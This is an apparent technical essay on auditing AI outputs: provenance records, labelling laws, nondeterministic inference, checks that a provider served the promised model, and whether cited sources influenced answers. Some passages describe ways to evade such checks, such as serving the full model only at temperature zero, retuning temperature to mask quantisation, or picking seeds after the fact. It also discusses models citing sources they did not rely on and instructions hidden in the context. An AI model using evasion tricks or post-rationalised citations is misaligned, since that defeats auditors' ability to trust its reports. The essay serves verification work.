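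Engineers use OpenTelemetry to monitor running software. Its basic unit, the span, is a log entry for one operation, such as a call to a model. The conventions always require only the type of operation and the provider, and they require the model's name when it is available. Prompts, system instructions and replies are not logged unless the operator opts in, and the documentation warns that they are likely to contain sensitive information. A company can therefore follow the conventions and still have no copy of what the model received. Logging software may also record the wrong provider, because many services use the same interface as OpenAI.

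These conventions are changing quickly. Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.37 stopped logging each message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many entries that they were hard to search. Version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, which the bank's auditor would want. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of 21 August.

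*A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (Egami and Hamasaki, 2026) bases its schema on nine questions that a record should answer. The questions are which prompts, model and settings produced the content, who wrote the prompts, when the run took place, who modified the result, what reasoning and confidence accompanied it, and what its digital signature is. The schema splits the prompt into parts such as role, background, requirements and output format, so software can check an output against each instruction. None of the questions covers retrieval, tool calls or filters.

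The sample record shows how a signed record can still have gaps. It lists a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 2,000 tokens but no seed, so it would not allow an exact replay. The field for the generated article begins with the model's planning, "We need to write a news article", probably because the software that separates reasoning from output did not recognise this model's format. The signature would confirm that nobody had altered the field since signing, but it would not correct the mistake.

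Egami and Hamasaki tested the schema as a way to choose training data. Three larger models answered each prompt, and the researchers trained a small model on either a randomly chosen answer or the one that best followed the instructions. The small model met 47.3 per cent of the requirements in new prompts after training on the best answers, compared with 45.5 per cent after training on random ones. The gain is small, and another AI model did the scoring without a check against human judgement. The comparison also doesn't show that the schema was necessary, because an evaluator could have chosen the best answers from unstructured prompts. The experiment did not test whether such records help anyone audit or challenge an output.

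| Format | Minimum content | Prompt | Retrieved passages | Human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vCon draft | Vendor, model name, time | Optional | In the prompt or as attachments | No dedicated field |
| C2PA (new AI-made file) | Time, software, source code for AI, hash tied to the file | Optional | As input items | Yes |
| PROV | Nothing specific to AI | As a general entity | As general entities | As activities |
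| OpenTelemetry (model call) | Operation, provider | Off by default | Separate span | No dedicated field |
| Egami and Hamasaki | No stated minimum | Yes, in parts | Only within the prompt | Yes |

### Labels that the law requires

Several governments require AI developers to mark generated content. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It exempts some systems, including tools that only assist with standard editing. It does not prescribe C2PA or any other format, or list required fields.

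California's AI Transparency Act (2024) is more specific. Where technically feasible, developers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. The disclosure can also link to a web page with this information. The Act's disclosure rules don't cover text, so they wouldn't apply to the bank's chat reply.

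China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels in many settings and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label marks the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

None of these rules requires the file to contain the prompt, the retrieved passages or the decoding settings. If the bank marked every reply, it would correctly mark both the answer based on the old tariff and the one based on the new tariff as AI-made. With California's fields, the two marks would differ only in their times and identifiers. Such a mark therefore can't help the customer show that her answer was wrong, or help an auditor find out why.

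The mark is meant to show whether a machine made something, such as a realistic photograph on a social network. A generation record in the developer's private database doesn't help someone who comes across that photograph. A provider could use the identifier in the mark to look up a stored generation record, but this works only if the provider keeps the record and lets the person asking see it. The labelling requirements described here include neither duty.

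### A transcript without the access check

Many companies already store every question and answer. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls this a transcript and argues that it is not an audit trail. In its hypothetical example, an internal assistant answers an employee's question about executive pay using data the employee has no right to see. The pay figure may be correct, and the company can show what the employee asked, what the assistant replied and when.

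Several events could have produced the same transcript. The software may have skipped the access check, in which case engineers need to fix the software. The check may have run and approved the file because someone had assigned the employee the wrong role, in which case the company needs to correct its staff directory. Or the software may have retrieved nothing confidential, and the model may have taken the figure from a public annual report, in which case there was no breach.

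If the company had also saved the rendered prompt, an investigator could see whether the confidential file was in the context. But the prompt would not show whether the access check had failed to run or had used the wrong role. To tell which, the company would need a log entry from the check itself, with the employee's identity and role, the file, the version of the rule and the decision. ISACA would also include in the trail any data to which the system denied access. Refusals logged the same morning would be good evidence that the check was running.

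ISACA's standard is stricter than the bank customer's dispute requires, since nobody questions her right to see the tariff. Even a vCon record with every field filled in might not settle the pay case, because the provenance object has no field for an access decision.

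## What it means to reproduce an output

If every field of its record were filled in, the bank could run the same model again on the saved context. Whether that counts as reproducing the answer depends on how closely the two answers have to match.

The strictest standard for reproducing an output is to generate the same text, token for token. Engineers need this for debugging. If they change one line of a system prompt and the answer changes, they want to be sure that line was the cause. The standard is also simple to check, since two texts either match or don't.

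A looser standard requires the text to match only within numerical tolerance. Each recorded token must be the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen at that point, or one whose score was close enough that rounding could explain the difference. An auditor without the provider's hardware can use this standard to check whether the provider ran the promised model.

The loosest standard is a matching distribution of answers, meaning that repeated runs give each answer about as often as the original system would. Researchers who study how often a model makes some mistake usually need nothing stricter. In an invented example, the bank runs the saved context 50 times with different seeds and gets "no fee" 35 times, an estimated rate of 70 per cent with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The bank now knows that its assistant would have misled most customers who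 asked this question while the old tariff was in the index, but it can't tell from these runs which customers were misled.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

The same context can produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports an experiment in which the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

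The differences start with rounding, as they did in the quantised files, but here they depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 at every step and ends with 100. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

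The order of addition depends on how busy the server is, because providers process requests in batches to keep their hardware occupied. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example. When a request is alone in its batch, the software splits its sum between two processor cores, which add the numbers in pairs. When three more requests join, there is enough work for each core to handle whole requests, adding the numbers in each from left to right. With the numbers above, the bank customer's sum would be 101 at a quiet moment and 100 at a busy one.

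Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work plays no part when a language model generates text, although many engineers had blamed it for varying outputs. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same answers. But a customer can't control what other customers ask at that moment, so the variation looks random to her. In the formula y = F(W, c, d, s, e), the other requests belong to e, and a record of her run would not normally include them.

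Most of these tiny differences have no visible effect because one token leads by a wide margin. When two candidates are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can swap them, and the model then builds on different text. The result can matter more than the choice between "Queens" and "New York City". In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server that always picked the top token, and its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent.

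### The price of identical text

Software is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting three kinds of operation so that each always adds in the same order. One of them, attention, combines information from all the earlier tokens and often divides a long context among several cores. With four cores, ordinary software splits 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, but may use a different number of pieces when the load changes. The lab's version always cuts after every 256 tokens, leaving a last piece of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were the same.

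They were also slower to produce. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent for its own version, compared with 62 per cent for the lab's.

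A provider can't easily restrict the slowdown to customers who want reproducible output. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed identical text. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and total output per second fell by 56 per cent. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly reserve reproducible output for debugging and verification.

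Newer methods slow generation less. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary fast routines and pad the batch with dummy entries so that its size stays constant during generation. Their system handled 15 to 324 per cent more work than batch-invariant software did. Xin and colleagues found that batch-invariant routines aren't enough if the serving software still chooses among them according to the load, so they fix those choices in advance. In their tests, the time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of standard software. With the built-in deterministic modes of two widely used open-source serving programs, it was 1.59 to 6.34 times as long for SGLang and 2.83 to 10.3 times as long for vLLM. These slowdowns are much larger than the one LMSYS reported for SGLang, but Xin and colleagues used larger models spread over four processors and compared against a newer version of the standard software.

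Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee reproducibility if there is a change in the hardware, the software version, the number format or how the operator divides the model among processors. A record meant for exact replay has to include all four.

Anyone who runs an open model can now turn on deterministic inference. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as a beta feature, lists the models that have passed its tests and warns that it may reduce performance. SGLang leaves its deterministic mode off by default and accepts a seed with each request, so runs above temperature zero can also repeat exactly. The operator has to turn the mode on before the run that someone later disputes, because turning it on afterwards makes replays match one another but not necessarily the original.

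The bank rents its model and has fewer options. OpenAI used to tell developers that if the seed, the other settings and a "system fingerprint" (a code for the server configuration) all matched, outputs would "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, cautioned that some variation was "not uncommon" even then. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. A bank using these services could not count on getting the same text back, even if it saved every setting it sent.

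### Checking a text within numerical tolerance

A verifier can check an output without reproducing the exact text by measuring how far each recorded token is from the one it would have chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference". It works with the noise-based sampling method that Aboulalaâ describes. A given seed always produces the same noise, so an honest provider and the verifier can differ only through rounding in the scores.

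The check has five steps.

1. The verifier gets the context, the recorded output, the decoding settings and the seed, and loads a trusted copy of the weights.
2. It runs the model once over the context and the recorded output together, which gives a score, or logit, for every candidate at every position.
3. It recreates the noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits. The candidate with the highest total is the verifier's own choice.
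4. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from that highest total. The difference is the margin.
5. It averages the margins over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

In an ordinary replay, one early difference can change everything after it. The second step avoids this because the verifier evaluates each token using the recorded text before it, rather than text it generates itself. This is also faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all the positions at once.

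As a formula, the margin is

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T × g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T × g[t*]),

where ℓ is a logit, g the noise, T the temperature, t* the provider's token and t̂ the verifier's choice. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero.

Suppose the verifier computes logits of 2.00 for token A and 1.95 for token B, the noise is 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.30 and 2.35, so the verifier would choose B. The provider returned A, which gives a margin of 0.05, and rounding could easily explain a difference that small. If the provider's hardware had computed logits of 2.03 and 1.92, its totals would have been 2.33 and 2.32, and it would have correctly chosen A. If the provider had instead returned a token with a total of 0.60, the margin would be 1.75, and rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

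A single token's margin proves little either way, so evidence has to be combined over many tokens. In honest runs of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.12. When the weights were quantised to 4 bits, about one in 100 had a margin above 1.04, but more than nine in ten still had a margin of zero.

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's. Their detailed results for three models are less uniform. The verifier used H200 graphics processors and vLLM in all of these runs.

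| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same processor and software | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Honest, older processor (A100) | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, different serving software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Saved attention data compressed to 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
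| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three-quarters of the tokens match, because in ordinary text one word is usually much more likely than the alternatives. Even a match rate of 90 per cent is therefore a bad result. In the last column, an honest provider with different serving software matched less often than one that had compressed its attention data or raised the temperature. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main comparison for this model, and they say users must decide whether such differences are acceptable.

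A verifier learns more from the size of the margins than from the match rate. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 4-bit model's average margin over 300 tokens exceeded an honest provider's more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The 8-bit compression took thousands of tokens to detect reliably. When the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware, a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was not detected even after 10,000 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A few thousand tokens were enough when the hardware matched the provider's.

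A provider running a 4-bit model can lower the temperature until its tokens are, on average, exactly as probable as they should be. A test that measures only average probability then does little better than guessing. Token-DiFR also resists this trick, because the individual tokens still don't match those the seed should produce.

Token-DiFR would be much less useful to the bank's customer. The reply "Early repayment carries no fee." has fewer than ten tokens, and with ten tokens the 4-bit model's average exceeded the honest model's only 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Token-DiFR could expose a supplier that routinely quantised its models, but it would rarely show whether the supplier had done so for one short reply.

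The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models, while the developer of a closed model can use it to check its own servers. The verifier also has to know exactly how the provider samples tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. For one version of it, they suggest that the provider also record, for each token, whether the large model accepted the small model's proposal, replaced it or added a token of its own.

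At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so anyone can check an open model without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the unquantised model, and Silicon Flow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them were using an older prompt template with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of the gap and is hardly misconduct. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by serving the full model only when the temperature is zero.

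### Fingerprints of the calculation

A model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its scores, change slightly even when the chosen token stays the same, so they contain more evidence per token than the text does. In TOPLOC, an earlier method, the provider saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. A verifier then runs the model over the same text and compares its activations with the saved ones.

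Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, compresses the full set of activations. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to build the same random matrix P. Each multiplies its activations by P, which reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps eight. They then measure the distance between the two short lists, d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖, where a is the provider's set of activations and â the verifier's. Random compression of this kind roughly preserves the distances between activations. In tests on the same three models, Activation-DiFR needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

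Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly, so this method could check the bank's single sentence. But the provider has to compute and save the fingerprint during the run, and nobody can add it to the record later.

### Could have produced, or did produce

A matching activation fingerprint doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Suppose a bank employee types "Early repayment carries no fee." by hand and then runs the model over the sentence. The model computes genuine activations for words it didn't generate. Karvonen and colleagues distinguish between reconstructability, which means that some run of the model fits the text, and generation authenticity, which means that the model's own sampling produced it. Activation fingerprints can establish only reconstructability. They are still useful against cost-cutting, because a provider has to run the full model to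 fake them and so saves nothing.

Token-DiFR comes closer to establishing authenticity. The employee's sentence would pass only if every word were the one that the sampling noise selected. But someone who can choose the seed afterwards can try seeds until one produces the sentence. If the model would write that sentence in one run out of ten, this takes ten attempts on average, and the finished record looks genuine. The search would be hopeless for a page of text, but for a short answer the check is meaningful only if the customer supplies the seed or a rule fixes it in advance.

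The check also assumes that the recorded context is accurate. If the bank replaced the old tariff with the current one in its records, "no fee" would probably become an unlikely answer, and the margins might reveal the change. The margins might not reveal the deletion of an earlier message that had little effect on the wording. The arithmetic also doesn't show when a run took place, since the bank could generate a suitable answer months later. Evidence of what happened on the day has to come from elsewhere, such as a log held by a third party or secure hardware that signs a statement about the run.

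### Runs that nobody can repeat

All of these checks require the model, and the bank can use its rented model only until the developer retires it. The developer may still have the weights after that and could agree to repeat a run. With an open model, anyone who kept a copy can continue the checks, although an exact replay also requires the old serving software and suitable hardware. Running the saved context on the successor model is a poor substitute, because even if the successor's answer included the one per cent charge, that would not explain why the retired model's answer was "no fee". An operator that expects a dispute should do its test runs before the retirement date.

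Some stored conversations are hard to replay even while the model is available. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks, which the developer's software sends back with the next turn. According to Anthropic, these blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and only Fable 5.2 and the related Mythos 5.2 can read them. If an outside auditor replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the service drops the blocks and answers anyway, so the model works from less context than it originally had. The service lists the dropped blocks only if the auditor requests the list with a special setting.

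Long sessions with AI agents can also be hard to reproduce. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that developers can replace an agent's tools in the middle of a session, and that its service now condenses long contexts in the background by default. A replay from the original messages could give the model the full text where it originally had a condensed version, along with tools it didn't have at the time. The record therefore needs to include the context as it stood at each call to the model.

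Tools also complicate a replay. Live data, such as the weather in Vienna, will have changed since the original run. Some tools also have side effects. If the bank's assistant could issue refunds, replaying a conversation might pay the customer twice. The usual fix is to disconnect the tools and give the model the saved results, but this fails if the model makes a call that wasn't in the original run, because there is no saved result for it. Token-DiFR avoids this problem because the recorded calls and results are already part of the text it checks. Neither approach can show whether the tool's answer was right.

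### Whether an audit needs a replay

An output that nobody can reproduce is harder to audit, though auditing it may still be possible. A generation record is usually the operator's own account of events, and repeating the calculation is one of the few ways to check that account independently.

But checking a calculation is only part of an audit. The bank's auditor can answer most questions about the index and its update schedule from saved documents and logs. Anthropic's engineers also traced the sampling bug of August 2025, although it appeared only intermittently.

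An auditor can also check decisions made around the model without running it. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, deal with gateways that may switch to another supplier when the first one fails. The customer states in advance which suppliers and fallbacks are acceptable. At the end of each request, the gateway's software signs a summary covering the route taken, the usage, the price and the complete response. The auditor then compares the route with the customer's instructions. A prototype completed 30 live requests, but each had only one route, so they did not test the rules on switching. The usage figures still come from the supplier.

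A few random checks can test whether a provider cheats routinely, without a replay of every output. *IMMACULATE* (2026) argues that a provider gains from cheating only if it cheats on a sizeable share of requests. If each check is conclusive and the provider diverts 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, 30 random checks will catch at least one diverted request with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If it diverts 1 per cent, the probability drops to 26 per cent. *TensorCommitments* (2026) considers re-running a model for every answer far too expensive, and looks for a way to let customers check a run without repeating it. Random checks, like the batch tests of a model's identity, rarely settle a dispute over a single answer.

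The claim does hold for the narrow question of whether the recorded model, with the recorded context and settings, computed the recorded text. To answer it, an auditor needs either some form of re-run or evidence secured during the original run. If the bank's supplier used a 4-bit copy of the model on the day the customer asked, without telling the bank, no document at the bank would show it. Once the supplier had retired the model, nobody outside the supplier could test for it either.

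## Retrieved, cited and influential sources

While the bank can still run the model, it can test whether an answer depended on a particular passage by removing that passage from the saved context, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. Replaying the model with the full context doesn't show which of the supplied documents the answer depended on, and neither does a list of search results or the answer's own citations.

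### Four sets of documents

In a variation of the bank's case, the search index holds both last year's tariff and the current one. The search returns four documents, but the application layer has room for only three, so it drops the lowest-ranked one, the current tariff. The context contains last year's tariff, a loan guide that explains how to repay early but gives no price, and a glossary that defines "early repayment fee". The assistant replies "Early repayment carries no fee" and cites the loan guide.

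| Document | Retrieved | In the context | Cited | Changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tariff | Yes | No | No | No |
| Glossary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loan guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last year's tariff | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Retrieved documents are those the search returned, and the context contains the passages that the software passed to the model. Cited sources are those named in the answer. Influential sources are those without which the model would have given different information.

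An auditor who had only the search results would conclude that the model had received the right tariff but hadn't used it. With the saved context, the auditor would see the old tariff but couldn't be sure it caused the answer, because the context also contained two other passages. If the customer followed the citation, she would find a guide with no price in it.

### Retrieval logs

A log can record the first two sets. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library that records each step of a run as an event, linked to the earlier events it depended on. A conclusion links to the model run, the run to the retrieval, and the retrieval to the source documents, with a hash of each retrieved passage. The bank's auditor could follow these links from "no fee" back to everything the model received. But the trail would list the glossary in the same way as the old tariff, because it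 records which sources the software supplied, not which ones affected the answer. To explain why the current tariff was missing, the log would also have to list the results the software rejected, with their ranks.

Outsiders see only as much of the log as the operator releases. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the pages in search logs with the pages cited in about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, given by 11 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Perplexity's models listed a median of ten pages and cited five. Google's models gave no clickable citation in 92 per cent of answers.

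OpenAI's models seemed to do best, with a median of two pages listed and two cited. However, 7 per cent of the links in their answers did not appear in their logs. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages, though the models may also have produced some addresses from memory. All these models are now old, but a provider's citations still look more complete than they are if it trims its log.

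### Whether a cited source was used

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Suppose a model produces "Berlin" from its training and then attaches a retrieved page that names Germany's capital. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same text as if the model had relied on the page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

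To look for it, they took a few words from an answer, pasted them into a passage that did not support the answer, and ran the model again. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. It cited the doctored passage in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the original answer had already cited it for something else.

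In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article was still in the context. Similar switches occurred for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

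The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Counting any citation of such a passage, the model cited the undoctored version every time and the doctored version 79 to 90 per cent of the time, so the high rate for doctored passages is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so it is unclear how much of their 55 per cent the planted words caused.

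Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may have had a legitimate reason to cite the doctored passage, since the passage did contain the claim's words after the planting and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. The experiment is good evidence that a few matching words can attract a citation, but weaker evidence that the original citations were unfaithful. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model did no better on this test, and one was significantly worse on one of the four sets. Their training rewarded correct answers, and none of the rewards depended on which passage the model cited.

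Other evidence suggests that citation depends partly on superficial features. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reformatted 113 texts as bulleted lists without changing a word, and its measure of citation rose by 6.7 percentage points. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The process behind that decision can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer. In the bank's case, the phrase "early repayment" in the loan guide might therefore be enough for the model to cite it.

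### Influence by removal

The direct way to find influential sources is to remove them one at a time.

1. Run the model on the saved context and keep the answer and its citations.
2. Delete one document, leaving the question, settings and seed as they were.
3. Run the model again and measure how far the result differs.
4. Put the document back and repeat with the next one.

*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which concerns how publishers' pages appear in AI answers, points out that removing a document moves the later ones forward, which can change how a model uses them. Filling the gap with other text preserves the positions, but the filler may also affect the answer. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps each document's label fixed, so that a source does not seem to change because its number went from 3 to 2. The auditor should also run the unaltered context several times, since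 server load alone can change an answer.

For the measurement, Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, take as their target the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is a word's probability with the document in the context and q its probability without it, the divergence is

D = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where the sum runs over all candidate words. With last year's tariff in the context, "no", "a" and "an" have their earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Suppose that without it they have 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The divergence is then

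0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.20) + 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.50) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.30) ≈ 0.58.

If removing the glossary changed the probabilities only to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the divergence would be about 0.001.

The software that Faizan and Alharthi used did not give them these probabilities, so they scored the visible output instead:

score = 0.8 × (change in answer) + 0.2 × (change in citations).

Each change is one minus the overlap, which is the number of items the two versions share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The items are words for the answer and sources for the citations. The table applies the score to invented results for the bank. The original answer was "Early repayment carries no fee", and it cited the loan guide.

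| Document removed | New answer | New citation | Change in answer | Change in citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's tariff | "Early repayment carries a fee" | Loan guide | 0.33 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Loan guide | "Early repayment carries no fee" | Last year's tariff | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Glossary | "You can repay early without charge" | Loan guide | 0.90 | 0 | 0.72 |

The two answers in the first row share four of their six distinct words, so the overlap is 0.67 and the change is 0.33. Only this removal would have given the customer different information, yet the glossary scores much higher because the answer happened to be worded differently. The loan guide gets 0.20 only because the model cannot cite a document that has been removed. *Measuring GEO Visibility* warns against using citations alone as a measure of influence for this reason. An auditor would do better to compare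 what the answers mean, in this case whether each one promises free repayment.

The surface score can also miss real influence. Faizan and Alharthi prove that if the model always picks the most probable word and is confident in its choices, a change in wording implies a divergence above a certain minimum. The reverse does not hold. If removing a document lowered the probability of "no" from 0.90 to 0.60 and raised that of "a" from 0.10 to 0.40, the model would still pick "no" and the surface score would be zero, although the divergence would be about 0.23.

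### What ProvenAI measured

Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered 53.5 per cent of them correctly, with a citation fidelity of 71.6 per cent.

In this paper, citation fidelity means agreement between the titles the model cited and the titles the benchmark lists as supporting the answer. The measure combines the share of cited titles that are on the list with the share of listed titles that the model cited. A model could score perfectly by answering from memory and then attaching the right titles. The 18-point gap is good evidence that citing the expected documents is different from answering correctly, but neither figure measures whether the cited documents influenced the answer.

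Faizan and Alharthi switched off the removal tests for the full run. With ten documents per question, each question would have needed 11 runs, for a total of about 81,000. Their evidence for a gap between citation and influence is one worked example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited only the two expected documents. In the removal test, one of these fell below the threshold for influence, while seven uncited documents were above it. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

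The scores make this example less persuasive. The threshold was at least the median score for that question, so a document could fall below it and still have a large effect. The mean score over the ten documents was 0.97, and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest must have been at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document, including the cited source that the system labelled a "hallucinated citation", therefore changed most of the visible output. That could mean that many documents had a real influence, or only that the small model's wording was unstable. One example cannot show which explanation is right or how common the pattern is.

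### Fewer runs than documents

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that avoids a separate run for every source. It aims to identify the sources that cause a model to make a statement, which can differ from the sources that support it. For example, a model may misread a passage and make a statement that none of its sources support.

ContextCite removes random groups of sources and, for each group, calculates the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. It then fits a simple equation,

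ln(P / (1 − P)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

where P is that probability, v is 1 for a source left in and 0 for one taken out, and each weight w is that source's influence score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sources matter for any one statement. In one example it needed 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, where removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. If the old tariff raises the probability of "no" from 0.20 to 0.70, its weight is about 2.2.

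Each ContextCite run takes less computation than an ordinary model run, because the model scores the existing statement instead of generating a new answer. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the context, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. These tests favour the method because one source dominates. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not return.

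The bank could limit the cost further by testing only disputed answers. It would have to save the context when each answer was generated, but could wait to do the extra runs until a customer complained, provided the model was still available.

### Copies that hide each other

Suppose the context also contains last year's leaflet, which repeats that early repayment is free. The probability of "no" is 0.70 with either document or both, and 0.20 with neither. A test that removes one document at a time would therefore show no effect from either the tariff or the leaflet, even though the wrong answer depended on what they both contained.

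Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts in long reports with charts and tables. In a test sample of 154 questions, 19.5 per cent needed a fact that also appeared outside the places the benchmark had marked. In a larger pool that included the sample used to develop the method, the share for financial reports was 14 out of 26. An AI model did the annotation, and two people checked 60 of the questions. They mostly confirmed the copies it had found and identified a few it had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

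Yuan and colleagues then took questions that four models had answered correctly and blanked out the marked evidence. Between 41 and 56 per cent of the answers stayed correct after this, but not after every other known copy was blanked out too. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent of the four, 94 per cent of answers stayed correct after the first step and 53 per cent after the second, in a test with only 32 questions. Removing all the copies shows whether an answer depends on a fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, no combination of removals can show which copy the model used.

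An answer can also depend on a combination of documents. If one passage says that loans signed before 2020 can be repaid without a fee and another gives the date of the customer's loan, removing either may change the answer. Attributing the full change to each passage makes their individual effects add up to more than their combined effect.

One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a document's effect over every order in which the documents could join the context. In the example with two copies, the tariff and the leaflet would each receive 0.25, half of the combined effect of 0.50. But *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that an exact calculation needs a run for every possible subset, which is practical for about six documents. Six documents require 64 runs, and ten require 1,024.

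Database theory has more precise terms for these cases. Suppose the bank stores its current fees in two tables, one for the tariff and one for the leaflet. A query finds the product named in the customer's loan record and takes its one per cent fee from either table.

- Why-provenance identifies the rows that are enough to produce the result. Here there are two such sets: the loan record with the tariff row, and the loan record with the leaflet row.
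- Where-provenance identifies the cells from which the value was copied. These are the fee cells in the tariff and the leaflet. The loan record is not among them, because it helped to select the figure but did not contain it.
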